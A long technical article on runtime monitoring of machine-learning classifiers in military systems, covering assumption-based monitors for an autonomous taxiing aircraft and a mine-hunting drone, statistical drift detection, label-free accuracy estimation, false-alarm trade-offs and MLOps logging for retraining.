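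The study starts with a statistical analysis of the conditions in which the system works. Each test simulates a complete run down the runway and takes about three minutes, so testing every condition is infeasible. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next run, concentrating on the border between safe and unsafe conditions, where another result is most informative.

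One condition was the time of day. Developers had trained the network only on images from 9 a.m. It did well in the morning and even better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway in front of the camera. He and Schumann turned this into a rule that the system shall operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m.

A clock can check this assumption independently of the camera, but the assumption is rather crude. The system's success rate starts to fall half an hour before the rule stops it. The shadow depends on the position of the sun and the direction of the runway, so at the same clock time it differs between June and December. A second rule restricts the system to approved runways, which helps with direction but not with season. A better assumption would be that the aircraft's shadow does not fall in the camera's view, which software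 could calculate from the date, position and heading.

The monitor reads its signals once a second and checks them against 28 rules. These cover the surroundings (such as fog), the camera, the aircraft's position and the network's behaviour, including whether its estimates freeze or jump. None of the signals gives the correct value of what the network is estimating. Several, including the measure of fog, come from the same camera as the network's input, so the checks are only partly independent of the network.

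A decision rule that raised an alarm at every momentary breach would make the system unusable, and adding more checks makes this worse. If each of 20 independent checks is wrongly in alarm 1% of the time, at least one is in alarm 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). He and Schumann therefore tolerate short breaches. For example, their monitor allows the aircraft to be well to the right of the centreline and pointing further right for up to ten seconds.

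The allowance has to suit the speed. At 25 knots, or 12.9 metres per second, an aircraft pointing three degrees to the right moves sideways by:

12.9 × sin 3° × 10 = 6.7 metres in ten seconds

In several analyses, the study's safety limit was 40 feet (12.2 metres) from the centreline. At this speed, ten seconds would be too long for an aircraft already 6 metres to the right, and the fallback also needs time to act.

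When a rule stays broken, the monitor first checks whether the second of the developers' two networks is suitable. The first network is better overall but fails when dirt covers certain parts of the lens. The second is less accurate but less sensitive to dirt, so the system switches to it when dirt appears in one of those places. Manson describes the same weakness in military boats with a single camera, where a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking. If neither network is suitable, an assured fallback takes over, with some restrictions on what the aircraft can do. The handover can be gradual to avoid jolting the steering.

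Recovery, the last step, is the easiest to get wrong because small fluctuations near a limit could send control back and forth between components every few seconds. One of the 28 rules restricts how often the system may switch between any two components, including switching back. Engineers can also set a stricter limit for returning to a component than for leaving it. For example, the drone might stop using its classifier after five seconds above 2 metres per second, and resume using it only after 30 seconds below 1.8.

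In mine hunting, the classifier will already have labelled some contacts during those five seconds before the alarm. The software should then withdraw every label assigned since the breach began. Mine hunting is easier than flying in this respect, because an aircraft's past steering cannot be undone in the same way.

He and Schumann do not report how often the complete monitor raised false alarms or missed a failure. They show how to derive rules from tests and run them on board, but provide little evidence of how much safer the monitor makes the aircraft.

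Whether the method transfers to other tasks depends partly on whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network itself. Collins Aerospace raised this question in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), slides about a similar taxiing system. A taxiing aircraft can simply stop, although the company also wanted to avoid unnecessary stops. For the mine hunter, the speed check is much simpler than the classifier, but recognising weed from an echo sounder may require another trained model with its own envelope.

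Using a human analyst as the backup also relies on assumptions. If the drone went too fast, the analyst gets the same poor image as the classifier, so the planned response in the table is to repeat the strip. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues for keeping uses of AI narrow, because people can then judge what the results should look like. An analyst who has looked at thousands of weedy seabeds can make that judgment, but one who is seeing weed for the first time may be no better than the classifier.

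### Recording a broken assumption

When an assumption breaks, the drone should write a log entry for the MLOps pipeline with the assumption's number and version, the model version, the time and place, the measured value and the limit, the duration of the breach, and the system's response. The entry should also list every contact that the breach affected, and the drone should keep the raw sonar data for each one because engineers may later want to label the data for training.

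The entry should also point to the part of the safety argument that depends on the assumption. A safety argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives an example of such a link for an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, with poor visibility and no crosswind. In these conditions, a controller fault or hidden centreline markings can take the aircraft beyond its permitted distance from the centreline, and it may then leave the runway. If a monitor detects that the markings are hidden, engineers can follow the chain of events to the hazard and see which protections remain.

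He and Schumann's rules make this kind of tracing practical because each rule is numbered and linked to its source. The safety rules come from a risk analysis, the environmental rules from the design requirements, and the rules about broken equipment from a study of how parts fail.

For the mine hunter, suppose the claim is "the classifier finds at least 90% of mines in this channel". The evidence is a test on sand, so the claim depends on the assumption that the seabed is sandy. When the drone reaches weed, the test result is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim for that part of the channel. The navy should mark the area as unproven until an analyst or diver has checked it, even if the classifier labelled everything there correctly.

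How often an assumption fails also matters. Suppose a safety argument assumes that 2% of 2,000 contacts will fall outside the envelope, but 15% do. Analysts then have 300 contacts to examine instead of 40, which at five minutes each takes 25 hours instead of a little over three. Even if every alarm works as designed, the safety argument also depends on analysts checking contacts carefully, which they are unlikely to do when they are tired and have 7.5 times the expected work.

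Engineers should compare the log with any correct labels that arrive later. If conditions often exceed a limit but the model's labels are still nearly always right, the limit is probably too strict. Errors that occur while every stated assumption holds are more useful, because they point to a condition that nobody wrote down. Wrecked tanks among Maven's errors in clear summer weather would be an example.

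### Assumptions that no sensor can check

The drone's sensors cannot detect what a minelayer is planning. The safety argument may depend on the enemy using three known types of mine and not disguising them, and the drone could survey for months without recording anything that contradicts this. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, lists decoys, snow and dense foliage among the things that hinder Maven. A suitable monitor will detect snow but may miss a good decoy.

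Writing such an assumption down still helps. An intelligence officer can take responsibility for it and set an expiry date, after which the navy must renew it or stop relying on it. Reports of a new mine, or the capture of one, would make it expire early. Divers can also inspect a random sample of the contacts that the classifier labelled harmless. If they check 300 and find no mines, the true share of mines among such contacts at that time is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). This is evidence against a common disguise but does not rule out a rare one, since 1% of 2,000 contacts would still be 20 mines.

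Other assumptions concern what a detection means. In Syria in 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. Shabibi reports that the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat lost an arm, and his two friends died. He told NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is correct, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the assumption that a vehicle so close to the raid was hostile was wrong. A runtime monitor on the image model would have had no model error to flag.

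Manson describes a similar assumption in planning for a war in the western Pacific. Some of her interviewees argue that less accurate algorithms would be acceptable inside a declared area of sea because civilian ships would have had time to leave. Radio signals from ships could partly check this assumption, but a fishing boat with no transmitter, or with its transmitter switched off, would go undetected. The planned response therefore has to cover cases where nobody knows whether civilian ships remain. In those cases, a lethal system should not attack without separate evidence of what the target is.

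### Conditions that are each within limits

Separate limits can also miss dangerous combinations. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and killed its crew of two. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, its rules for firing, its autonomous operation and the Tornado's failure to broadcast. Checking each factor separately might not have revealed the danger they posed together.

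The drone has a simpler version of this problem. Its limits allow speeds up to 2 metres per second and heights up to 8 metres. Suppose engineers tested high speed only at the lowest height, and the greatest height only at low speed. At 1.8 metres per second and 7.2 metres, the drone is within both limits, but its images have fewer lines across each object and shorter shadows. The classifier might cope with either change alone but fail when they occur together.

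A curved limit can exclude that corner. Let *a* be the share of the speed range that the drone has used up, counting from 1 metre per second, and *b* the share of the height range, counting from 4 metres. The rule could be:

*a*² + *b*² ≤ 1

At 1.8 metres per second and 7.2 metres, both shares are 0.8 and their squares add up to 1.28, which is more than 1, so the drone is outside the envelope. At 1.6 metres per second and 6.4 metres, the sum is 0.72 and the drone is inside. The monitor by He and Schumann can use ellipses like this one and other shapes. One of its rules covers the aircraft's starting position and heading together, because an error in one may be safe only if the error in the other is small.

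Finding the shape of the safe region requires testing combinations of conditions, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Five conditions at three levels each give 243 combinations. Ten conditions give 59,049, and simulating each combination once would take 123 days at three minutes per run. Choosing runs near the safety border, as He and Schumann do, saves much of that time, but it can miss a small region of failure far from any border the software has found. Flying a real drone over real mines would cost far more than a simulated run.

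Many combinations of conditions will therefore remain untested when the navy fields the drone. Its software can store the combinations that engineers tested and measure how close current conditions are to the nearest one. If none is close, the cautious choice is to treat the drone as outside its envelope and send the contacts to an analyst, even if every instrument reads within its limit.

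## Detecting drift without knowing the right answers

Written limits cover only the conditions that engineers thought of. To notice anything else, monitoring software has to examine the drone's images and the classifier's labels without any right answers to compare them with. Radar operators have the same problem. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that targets appear at unpredictable times and places, so somebody has to check the echoes by hand or compare them with data from other sensors afterwards. The computer's health readings don't help, because accuracy can fall while processor and memory use stay normal, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) note in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies.

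A monitor that waits for the right answers, or labels, can detect drift too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier for mental-health data whose performance declined over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each. One monitor tracked precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. When labels arrived a week late, its alarms lagged by several steps. When they arrived a month late, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

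Most monitors therefore rely on proxy signals, which need only unlabelled data.

### Comparing a batch of images with the training data

A two-sample test measures how much two sets of data differ, then calculates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Engineers pick a threshold, often 5%, and the software raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it. With a 5% threshold, about 5% of tests will raise an alarm even if nothing has changed.

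Raw images are hard to compare because they contain so many numbers. Even a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000, according to Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a guide to a monitoring library. The monitoring software therefore usually passes each image through a trained network and takes the numbers from one of its inner layers. This shorter list, called an embedding, describes the shapes and textures in the image.

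The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one of those numbers at a time. Let *F*(*v*) be the share of images in which the number is *v* or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares:

*D* = maximum over *v* of |*F*old(*v*) − *F*new(*v*)|

With *n* old images and *m* new ones, the alarm level at a 5% threshold is roughly 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*). For 5,000 training images and 100 new ones, this is 0.14. If the number is below some value in 10% of the old images and 30% of the new ones, the gap is at least 0.20, which raises an alarm. With only 30 new images, the level is 0.25, so a gap of 0.20 would not raise an alarm. With 5,000 new images, a gap of 0.03 is enough. A low p-value can therefore come from a large change or just from a lot of data, so it does not show that the change matters.

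An embedding may have 512 numbers. Testing each at the 5% level would give about 26 false alarms per batch, so engineers often apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Seldon warns that this is too strict when the numbers are correlated, as they usually are. Separate tests also miss changes in combinations, for example if bright echoes and long shadows are each as common as before but no longer occur together.

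Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It uses a similarity score, *k*, that is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones:

*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖² / 2*σ*²)

MMD² = average *k*(old, old′) + average *k*(new, new′) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set but 0.5 between the sets, MMD² is 0.2. If nothing has changed, MMD² is close to zero. The software repeatedly shuffles the images between the two sets and recalculates MMD² to find out how large it can get by chance.

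The setting *σ* determines how far apart two embeddings can be and still count as similar, and a poor choice can hide a simple change. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) shifted people's ages by up to 20 years in a set of income records with 14 features. MMD with default settings almost never detected the shift, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected it on up to 90% of days.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the old values would have to move to match the new ones. For a single number, it equals the area between the two curves:

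*W* = ∫ |*F*old(*v*) − *F*new(*v*)| d*v*

If a change in the sonar's gain adds 2 to every value, *W* is 2, and if it adds 10, *W* is 10. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap reaches its maximum of 1 once the old and new values stop overlapping, so it is less useful for following drift that keeps growing.

DataEval's *Monitor shifts in operational data* demonstrates four detectors from the DataEval library, which was developed for the Pentagon's AI testing programme. It uses everyday photographs, with 5,717 for training and 5,823 standing in for operational data. The first detector separately tests each of the 512 numbers that represent an image, and the second uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The third trains a classifier to tell old images from new ones, which should be impossible if nothing has changed. The fourth measures how far each new image is from its nearest neighbours in the training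 set. None of the detectors raised an alarm on the original photographs, but all four did after the developers added random noise.

In another demonstration, the noise began 40% of the way through the data. The software divided the photographs into five consecutive groups, and all four detectors passed the first two and flagged the other three. This would help an engineer identify when a sensor began to fail. However, the detector that trains a classifier scored 0.62 on the first group, which was clean. The group passed only because the developers had raised the limit from 0.55 to 0.65 for this demonstration.

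The guide advises retraining when the detectors find drift. For a mine hunter this would often be a mistake, because none of the four detectors measures whether the classifier is making more errors.

### Scoring a single image

An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual one input is. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Here *z* is the image's embedding, *μ* is the average embedding in the training data, and *Σ* describes how the embedding's numbers vary together. An unusual value counts for more if that number varied little in training. Engineers might set the alarm level so that 95% of familiar images fall below it.

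Single-image scores and batch tests detect different changes. When the drone in the earlier example moves to the rocky coast, the share of contacts on rock rises from 10% to 60%. Each image may still look like the rock images in the training set, so they can all get normal scores, but a batch test will raise an alarm. If one object of an unknown type appears among 1,000 ordinary contacts, the batch hardly changes, but that object may get a very high score. A runtime monitor needs the score because it has to decide about a contact within seconds, while the engineers ashore also need the batch test.

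### Uncertainty and reconstruction error

The classifier's own uncertainty is another proxy signal. The usual measure is entropy, where *p* is the probability that the model gives each class:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

When a mine classifier assigns 95% probability to one of two classes, its prediction has an entropy of 0.29, and when it assigns 50% to each, the entropy is 1. Software can use the entropy of the prediction for one image as a score, or run a two-sample test on the entropies for a whole batch.

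DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty* applies this to an object detector for everyday scenes. The baseline was the Wasserstein distance between the entropies of the detector's predictions on two sets of 200 ordinary photographs. The distance was 0.20 times the baseline for a third ordinary set and 3.43 times the baseline for drone images taken over open water, for which the software raised an alarm. The example does not report how accurate the detector was on the drone images.

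Entropy is no use when a model is confidently wrong, as the Air Force's experimental targeting program was.

Reconstruction error does not depend on the classifier. Engineers train a second model, an autoencoder, to compress each image and rebuild it. Since it has practised only on training images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly:

reconstruction error = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

Here *x* is the original and *x̂* is the rebuilt version. A typical alarm level is three standard deviations above the average error on familiar data. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* used a simpler compression method, and its monitor never raised an alarm while the classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Smooth mud might cause the same failure at sea, because a plain image is easy to rebuild even if the model was never trained on one.

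### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Some methods go further and estimate accuracy. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, so an average of 0.9 means an estimated accuracy of 90%. The estimate is right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is correct 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count images below a confidence threshold instead. They choose a threshold *t* using labelled test data:

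share of test images with confidence below *t* = error rate in the test

estimated error rate in the field = share of field images with confidence below *t*

Suppose the mine classifier got 7.5% of its test images wrong, and its confidence was below 0.7 on 7.5% of all the test images. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 20% of the images from a new coast, its estimated accuracy there is 80%. On a range of image and text datasets, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

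Importance weighting, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes, reuses the labelled test data. Each test image counts for more if images like it have become more common:

estimated accuracy = average over the test data of *r* × *correct*

As before, *r* is the new probability of such an image divided by the old one, and *correct* is 1 if the model labelled it correctly and 0 otherwise. The earlier figure of 80% for the rocky coast was an estimate of this kind. Calculating it required the model's accuracy on each type of seabed and the new mix of seabeds. An echo sounder can measure that mix even when nobody knows which contacts are mines.

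A model may also be overconfident about rocks but not about mines, so MOVAL, the tool in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), corrects the model's confidence for each class separately. In medical imaging, this reduced the error in estimates of classification accuracy by 36.4% compared with existing methods.

Zang and colleagues tested several methods on real sea clutter, the unwanted echoes that a radar receives from waves. They used 71 recordings from a coastal radar in Yantai, China, made over less than three days in seas of varying roughness. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and estimated each one's error rate on the other 70. When the task was only to decide whether a target was present, estimates from average confidence were off by an average of 32 percentage points, and those from the threshold method by 27. These averages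 give equal weight to each range of error rates, so that many easy cases cannot outweigh a few bad ones. Both methods tended to underestimate the error rate, especially when the detector was doing badly.

Their own method, based on optimal transport, was off by 3.8 points, and a version with a threshold by 2.2. With five classes, the errors rose to 9.5 and 6.2 points, still far below the 31 to 38 points of the alternatives. The method compares the model's output with the class proportions in the training data. Suppose 10% of training contacts were mines, and the classifier now labels 100 contacts harmless with a confidence of 0.99. Average confidence gives an error rate of 1%. The transport method has to match ten of the contacts to "mine", at a cost of 0.99 each, and the other 90 to "harmless", at a cost of 0.01 each:

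(10 × 0.99 + 90 × 0.01) / 100 = 10.8%

If ten of the contacts really are mines, the true error rate is 10%, very close to the estimate of 10.8%. But if the navy has already cleared the channel, all 100 labels are right and the estimate is still 10.8%, because the method assumes that the proportions have not changed. That was probably nearly true in Yantai, where the radar watched one stretch of water with the same buoys in it for three days, but a navy moving from one minefield to another cannot assume it.

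### Why no estimate works for every kind of drift

Garg and colleagues proved that every method of estimating a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled images depends on an assumption about the kind of drift. Accuracy depends on which images arrive, P(*X*), and on the right answers for them, P(*Y* | *X*), but unlabelled images provide information only about P(*X*). If P(*Y* | *X*) can change in any way, many sets of right answers are compatible with the same images, and the classifier's accuracy differs between them. A method that uses only the images gives the same estimate in every case, so it must sometimes be wrong.

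The classifier described earlier finds 90% of mines and raises an alarm for 5% of harmless objects. In a test where 10% of contacts were mines, it raised 1,350 alarms per 10,000 contacts, 900 of them for mines. In a new channel, it raises only 585 per 10,000. To keep the example simple, suppose the software records only the classifier's label for each image. Two explanations then fit the data equally well.

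| | Label shift | Input drift |
|---|---|---|
| What stayed the same | How mines and harmless objects look | The chance that a given image shows a mine |
| Alarms | 585 | 585 |
| Mines among the alarms | 90 | 390 |
| Mines missed | 10 | 109 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 67% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 97% |

Unlike more unlabelled images, ten dives would probably help to choose between the two cases, since divers would expect to find one or two mines in the first and six or seven in the second.

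The proof rules out only estimates that make no assumptions, and engineers may often know what kind of drift to expect. For example, a storm that rearranges the seabed does not turn rocks into mines, so importance weighting is reasonable afterwards. But a minelayer who disguises mines changes P(*Y* | *X*) on purpose, and the drone's images may give no sign of it.

The threshold method did well on many natural changes but missed by 27 points in the radar results, so good results on one kind of drift are poor evidence that it will work on another. This weakens the further reply that the worst cases are rare.

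### Monitors designed to detect harmful drift

A monitor could perhaps raise an alarm only when harm is likely, without estimating accuracy. In one approach, engineers create variants of the classifier that all do well on familiar data, then compare their labels on a new batch. The variants mostly agree where the training data settled the answer, but they often disagree where it did not, and the original classifier is more likely to be wrong there.

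Detectron, a method from 2023, trains its variants to disagree as much as possible on the new batch, which requires the training data. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, which randomly varies only the last layer of the network and compares the highest disagreement rate with rates recorded earlier on familiar batches. A drone could run D3M without carrying the training data, which matters if the data are secret and an enemy might capture the drone.

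The table shows how often each method detected two changes that make models worse, with false alarms allowed on 10% of unchanged batches. In one, the photographs come from a newly collected version of a standard dataset. In the other, the tissue slides come from a different hospital.

| Detector | Photographs, batch of 10 | Photographs, batch of 50 | Tissue slides, batch of 10 | Tissue slides, batch of 50 |
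|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a learned similarity score | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% |
| Two-sample test on the model's outputs | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Ensemble of models | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Detectron | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

MMD did no better than chance with 50 photographs. D3M did well on images, but its results on heart-disease records varied widely between runs. With batches of 20 records, its detection rate averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

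A useful monitor also has to ignore harmless drift. The 2026 benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, who measured the effect of the switch from emergency to planned hospital admissions, covers seven harmful changes and seven harmless ones. They counted a change as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. They used batches of 128 and set each detector to raise false alarms on 5% of unchanged batches. These are the averages for each group of seven:

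| Detector | Alarms on harmful drift | Alarms on harmless drift |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 86% | 86% |
| Model's confidence | 95% | 55% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| CALD, their own method | 95% | 43% |

MMD raised an alarm on every batch of planned admissions, one of the harmless changes. CALD briefly retrains the model's output layers to contradict the model's original labels on the new batch while still labelling a set of familiar examples correctly. If the new batch resembles the familiar examples, these two aims conflict and errors on those examples stay high. An unusually low error is therefore a sign of drift.

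CALD's advantage over plain confidence is modest. The figures in the table are for the better of two models. With the other, CALD detected 77% of harmful drift and raised alarms on 53% of harmless drift. Nguyen and colleagues tuned one setting using examples of the drift itself, although they report that a fixed setting gave similar detection on average. They say the method cannot handle pure label shift, concept drift or deliberate attacks, so the proof by Garg and colleagues still applies to it.

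### False alarms and delays

A low false-alarm rate per test can still produce many false alarms. If software runs ten tests an hour and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, the expected number per day is:

10 × 24 × 0.01 = 2.4

That is 72 false alarms in a 30-day month. If harmful drift happens once a month and the monitor catches it, only one alarm in 73 is real.

To limit false alarms to one a month, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate per test from 1% to about 0.014%. The monitor would then miss smaller changes or need more images to detect them. Seldon describes this trade-off in terms of the expected run time, the average time a monitor runs before its first false alarm. At a rate of 1%, this is 100 tests, or ten hours. Increasing the expected run time also makes the monitor slower to react to real drift.

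Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms with less of a drawback. If the tests are independent, the expected number of false alarms drops to 240 × 0.01² per day, or about one every 42 days, and real alarms arrive six minutes later. But many monitors test overlapping batches, so the same odd images can trigger both alarms.

The actual false-alarm rate may also differ from the intended one. The population stability index, a common measure in banking, sorts values into ten bins and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share), with a usual alarm level of 0.2. When Singh simulated daily checks on unchanged data over 30 days, the index raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 and on 1.6 days with batches of 200. This is consistent with the contribution from chance alone, which is about 9 divided by the batch size, or 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for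 200. Singh's results for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test are harder to explain, because it raised false alarms on 0.2 to 0.4 days out of 30 in most cases, when a 5% threshold should produce 1.5 even for a single feature.

Measuring delay requires knowing when the drift began, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that such dates usually come from synthetic data. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts the first alarm within a set period after the drift begins as a true detection, further alarms in that period as repeats, and any outside it as false. Without the category for repeats, a detector that raised five alarms about the same storm would appear to have raised four false ones.

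Even detectors that receive the right answers can perform badly. *What Changed?* (2026) tested several that track a model's errors. One widely used method, DDM, had a false-alarm rate of 65% and took between 21 and 660 examples to detect drift. It raised false alarms on unchanged data at every setting the researchers tried. Another, Page–Hinkley, avoided them only at a setting where it missed every drift in one standard set of tests.

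A method based on betting gave no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect drift. It starts with a stake of 1 and, with each new example, bets that drift has begun. Without drift, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Engineers can therefore check the stake as often as they like without accumulating false alarms.

### Confirming an alarm with a hundred labels

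After an alarm, analysts can take a random sample of recent images and label them by hand. Suppose they label 100, and the classifier, which was 92.5% accurate in tests, got 80 right. The standard error of the new figure is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

The true accuracy is therefore probably between 72% and 88%, which is below both the test score and the required 90%. A classifier that was still 92.5% accurate would score this low in only about one sample in 20,000.

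The navy should decide in advance what result counts as a failure. If the rule is 16 or more errors in 100 images, a classifier with 90% accuracy fails about 4% of the time, and one that has dropped to 80% fails about 87% of the time. Detecting a smaller drop takes many more labels. Distinguishing 88% accuracy from 90% requires a standard error of about one percentage point, which takes roughly 1,000 labelled images.

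The share of mines that the classifier finds may also be a better measure than accuracy. If 1% of contacts are mines, a random sample of 100 contains one mine on average and provides almost no information about that share. Analysts would have to label about 10,000 contacts to get 100 mines, and some of their labels may be wrong, especially for objects half hidden in weed.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many unlabelled images. A second model, which can be too large to fit on a drone, supplies stand-in labels, and the true labels correct for its mistakes:

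estimated error = stand-in error on unlabelled images + (true error − stand-in error) on labelled images

Suppose the second model disagrees with the classifier on 15% of 1,500 unlabelled images. On 100 images that analysts have labelled, it disagrees on 16, but the classifier is wrong on 20. The estimated error rate is 15% + (20% − 16%), or 19%. A poor second model makes this estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average.

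In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate crossed the limit at step 600. Their monitor, which used both kinds of image, raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled images raised an alarm at about step 800. The unlabelled images therefore shortened the delay from about 200 steps to 160, but a monitor with no labels never raised an alarm. The experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, which is high for a military system, and a stricter setting would lengthen the delay.

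*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a method for deciding when to request labels if they are scarce. The method follows gradual drift from batch to batch and estimates the model's accuracy and the uncertainty of that estimate. When the uncertainty grows too large, it selects images for people to label.

In *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Garcia-Rubio and Heck used operators' corrections to the model as labels. They combined these corrections with images and the model's confidence into a "Drift Avoidance Value" for each type of target, such as tanks or people. The value alerts users to drift and indicates when to retrain. They tested an object detector, already trained on thousands of images, on 200 more. Retraining it with the corrections raised its accuracy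 by 3%.

The corrections are useful because they come from people already looking at the images. But operators can correct only the mistakes they notice, and they may miss the same camouflaged tank the model missed. The reported gain is also small. If the researchers measured it on about 200 images, it amounts to roughly six images, which could be chance. The gain measures the benefit of retraining and doesn't tell us how often the alerts are right.

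### Finding out whether a classifier has learned the wrong cause

A classifier can be accurate on past data because of a coincidence that later disappears. The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has a tool for this problem called AI Robustness (AIR). *Using end-to-end Causal Inference to Assess AI/ML Classifier Health* (Testa, 2024) presents AIR, which compares a classifier's predictions with an estimate of cause and effect. AIR needs records of what actually happened, so it is more useful for periodic checks than for alarms during a mission.

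In Testa's example, a military unit flies drones from two bases, Home and Away, and a classifier predicts whether each mission will bring back images. The classifier suggests that the choice of base hardly matters. Invented figures show how this could be misleading:

| | Easy regions | Difficult regions | Share of missions in difficult regions | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 90% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
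| Away | 80% | 60% | 25% | 75% |

Home does ten points better in both kinds of region, but it gets most of the difficult missions, so the overall rates are equal.

AIR first searches the data for causal links, using a list of what can affect what. Temperature can cause ice to build up on a drone, for instance, but not the other way round. It then works out which variables to hold constant, such as the type of region. Using two different sets of these variables, it makes two estimates of the effect of the base, each with a margin of error. If the classifier's own estimate falls outside both ranges, AIR reports significant bias. If it falls outside only one, the classifier is probably fine.

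In the example it fell outside both, and the tool identified the sensitivity of the region and the urgency of the mission as the data to examine before retraining. This result depends on the list of possible causes being right, and Testa described AIR as a work in progress.

A classifier that had learned only the overall rates in the table would predict 75% for each base and appear well calibrated on past missions. If commanders then swapped the two bases' workloads, Home would succeed 85% of the time and Away 65%, so both predictions would be off by ten percentage points.

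## From an alarm in the field to a retrained model

An alarm can withdraw a label or call in an analyst, but the classifier doesn't change until people ashore find out what went wrong, using only the data that the drone has saved and sent. *Fiddler Labs*, a product page from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, lists the functions that the MLOps pipeline must support: monitoring models after deployment, getting data off the vehicle, retraining quickly and compiling the new model for the vehicle's hardware. The list doesn't include labelling, which in mine hunting may take longer than all the rest.

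The table shows one workable arrangement for the mine-hunting drone.

| Step | Record that travels with the data | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Model version, sonar settings and firmware, position and its margin of error, any broken assumption | Engineers, before the mission |
| Selecting clips | Why the drone kept each clip, and the clip's chance of selection | Engineers write the rule, and the survey officer can override it |
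| Transfer | Checksum, security classification, list of missing files | Ship's captain |
| Diagnosis | Checks made, cause found, response chosen | Lead engineer and head sonar analyst |
| Labelling | The label, who gave it, and whether it rests on a dive, a camera image or an opinion | Head sonar analyst |
| Retraining | Versions of the dataset, the training code and the starting model | Model developer |
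| Release | Test results, new monitor limits, list of drones that received the model | Approving official |
| Rollback | Reason, time, and every contact that the withdrawn version labelled | Mission commander |

### What the drone has to save

The log entry for a broken assumption starts from a written limit. An alarm from a statistical test is not based on one, so the drone must record which test raised the alarm, the score, the alarm level and the images in the batch. Without the images, engineers know that something changed but cannot find out what.

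Logging the model version matters because a fleet rarely runs only one. If six drones carry version 12, four carry version 13, and errors rise only on the four, the new version is the likely cause. If the logs omit the version, the same errors look like mild drift across the whole fleet. Unlogged sonar settings can also mislead engineers, because an operator who doubles the range changes every image even though the seabed is the same.

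Position needs a margin of error because an underwater drone has no satellite navigation and its estimate of where it is gets worse until it surfaces. If the estimate could be wrong by 50 metres, the contact lies somewhere in a circle of this area:

π × 50² = 7,854 square metres, or about 0.79 hectares

On a seabed with 30 contacts per hectare, that circle holds about 24 of them. A diver who finds a mine there may have found a different object from the one in the clip, and engineers who label the clip with the diver's finding could train the classifier to call a rock a mine. They can avoid this by matching the pattern of neighbouring contacts, which is a reason to save a wider strip of sonar around each contact.

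Incomplete logs are a familiar problem outside defence too. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that used 20 interviews and a follow-up survey to examine mismatches between the parts of machine-learning systems. The most prominent mismatch in production was a lack of the measurements, logs and user feedback that engineers need to reproduce an error.

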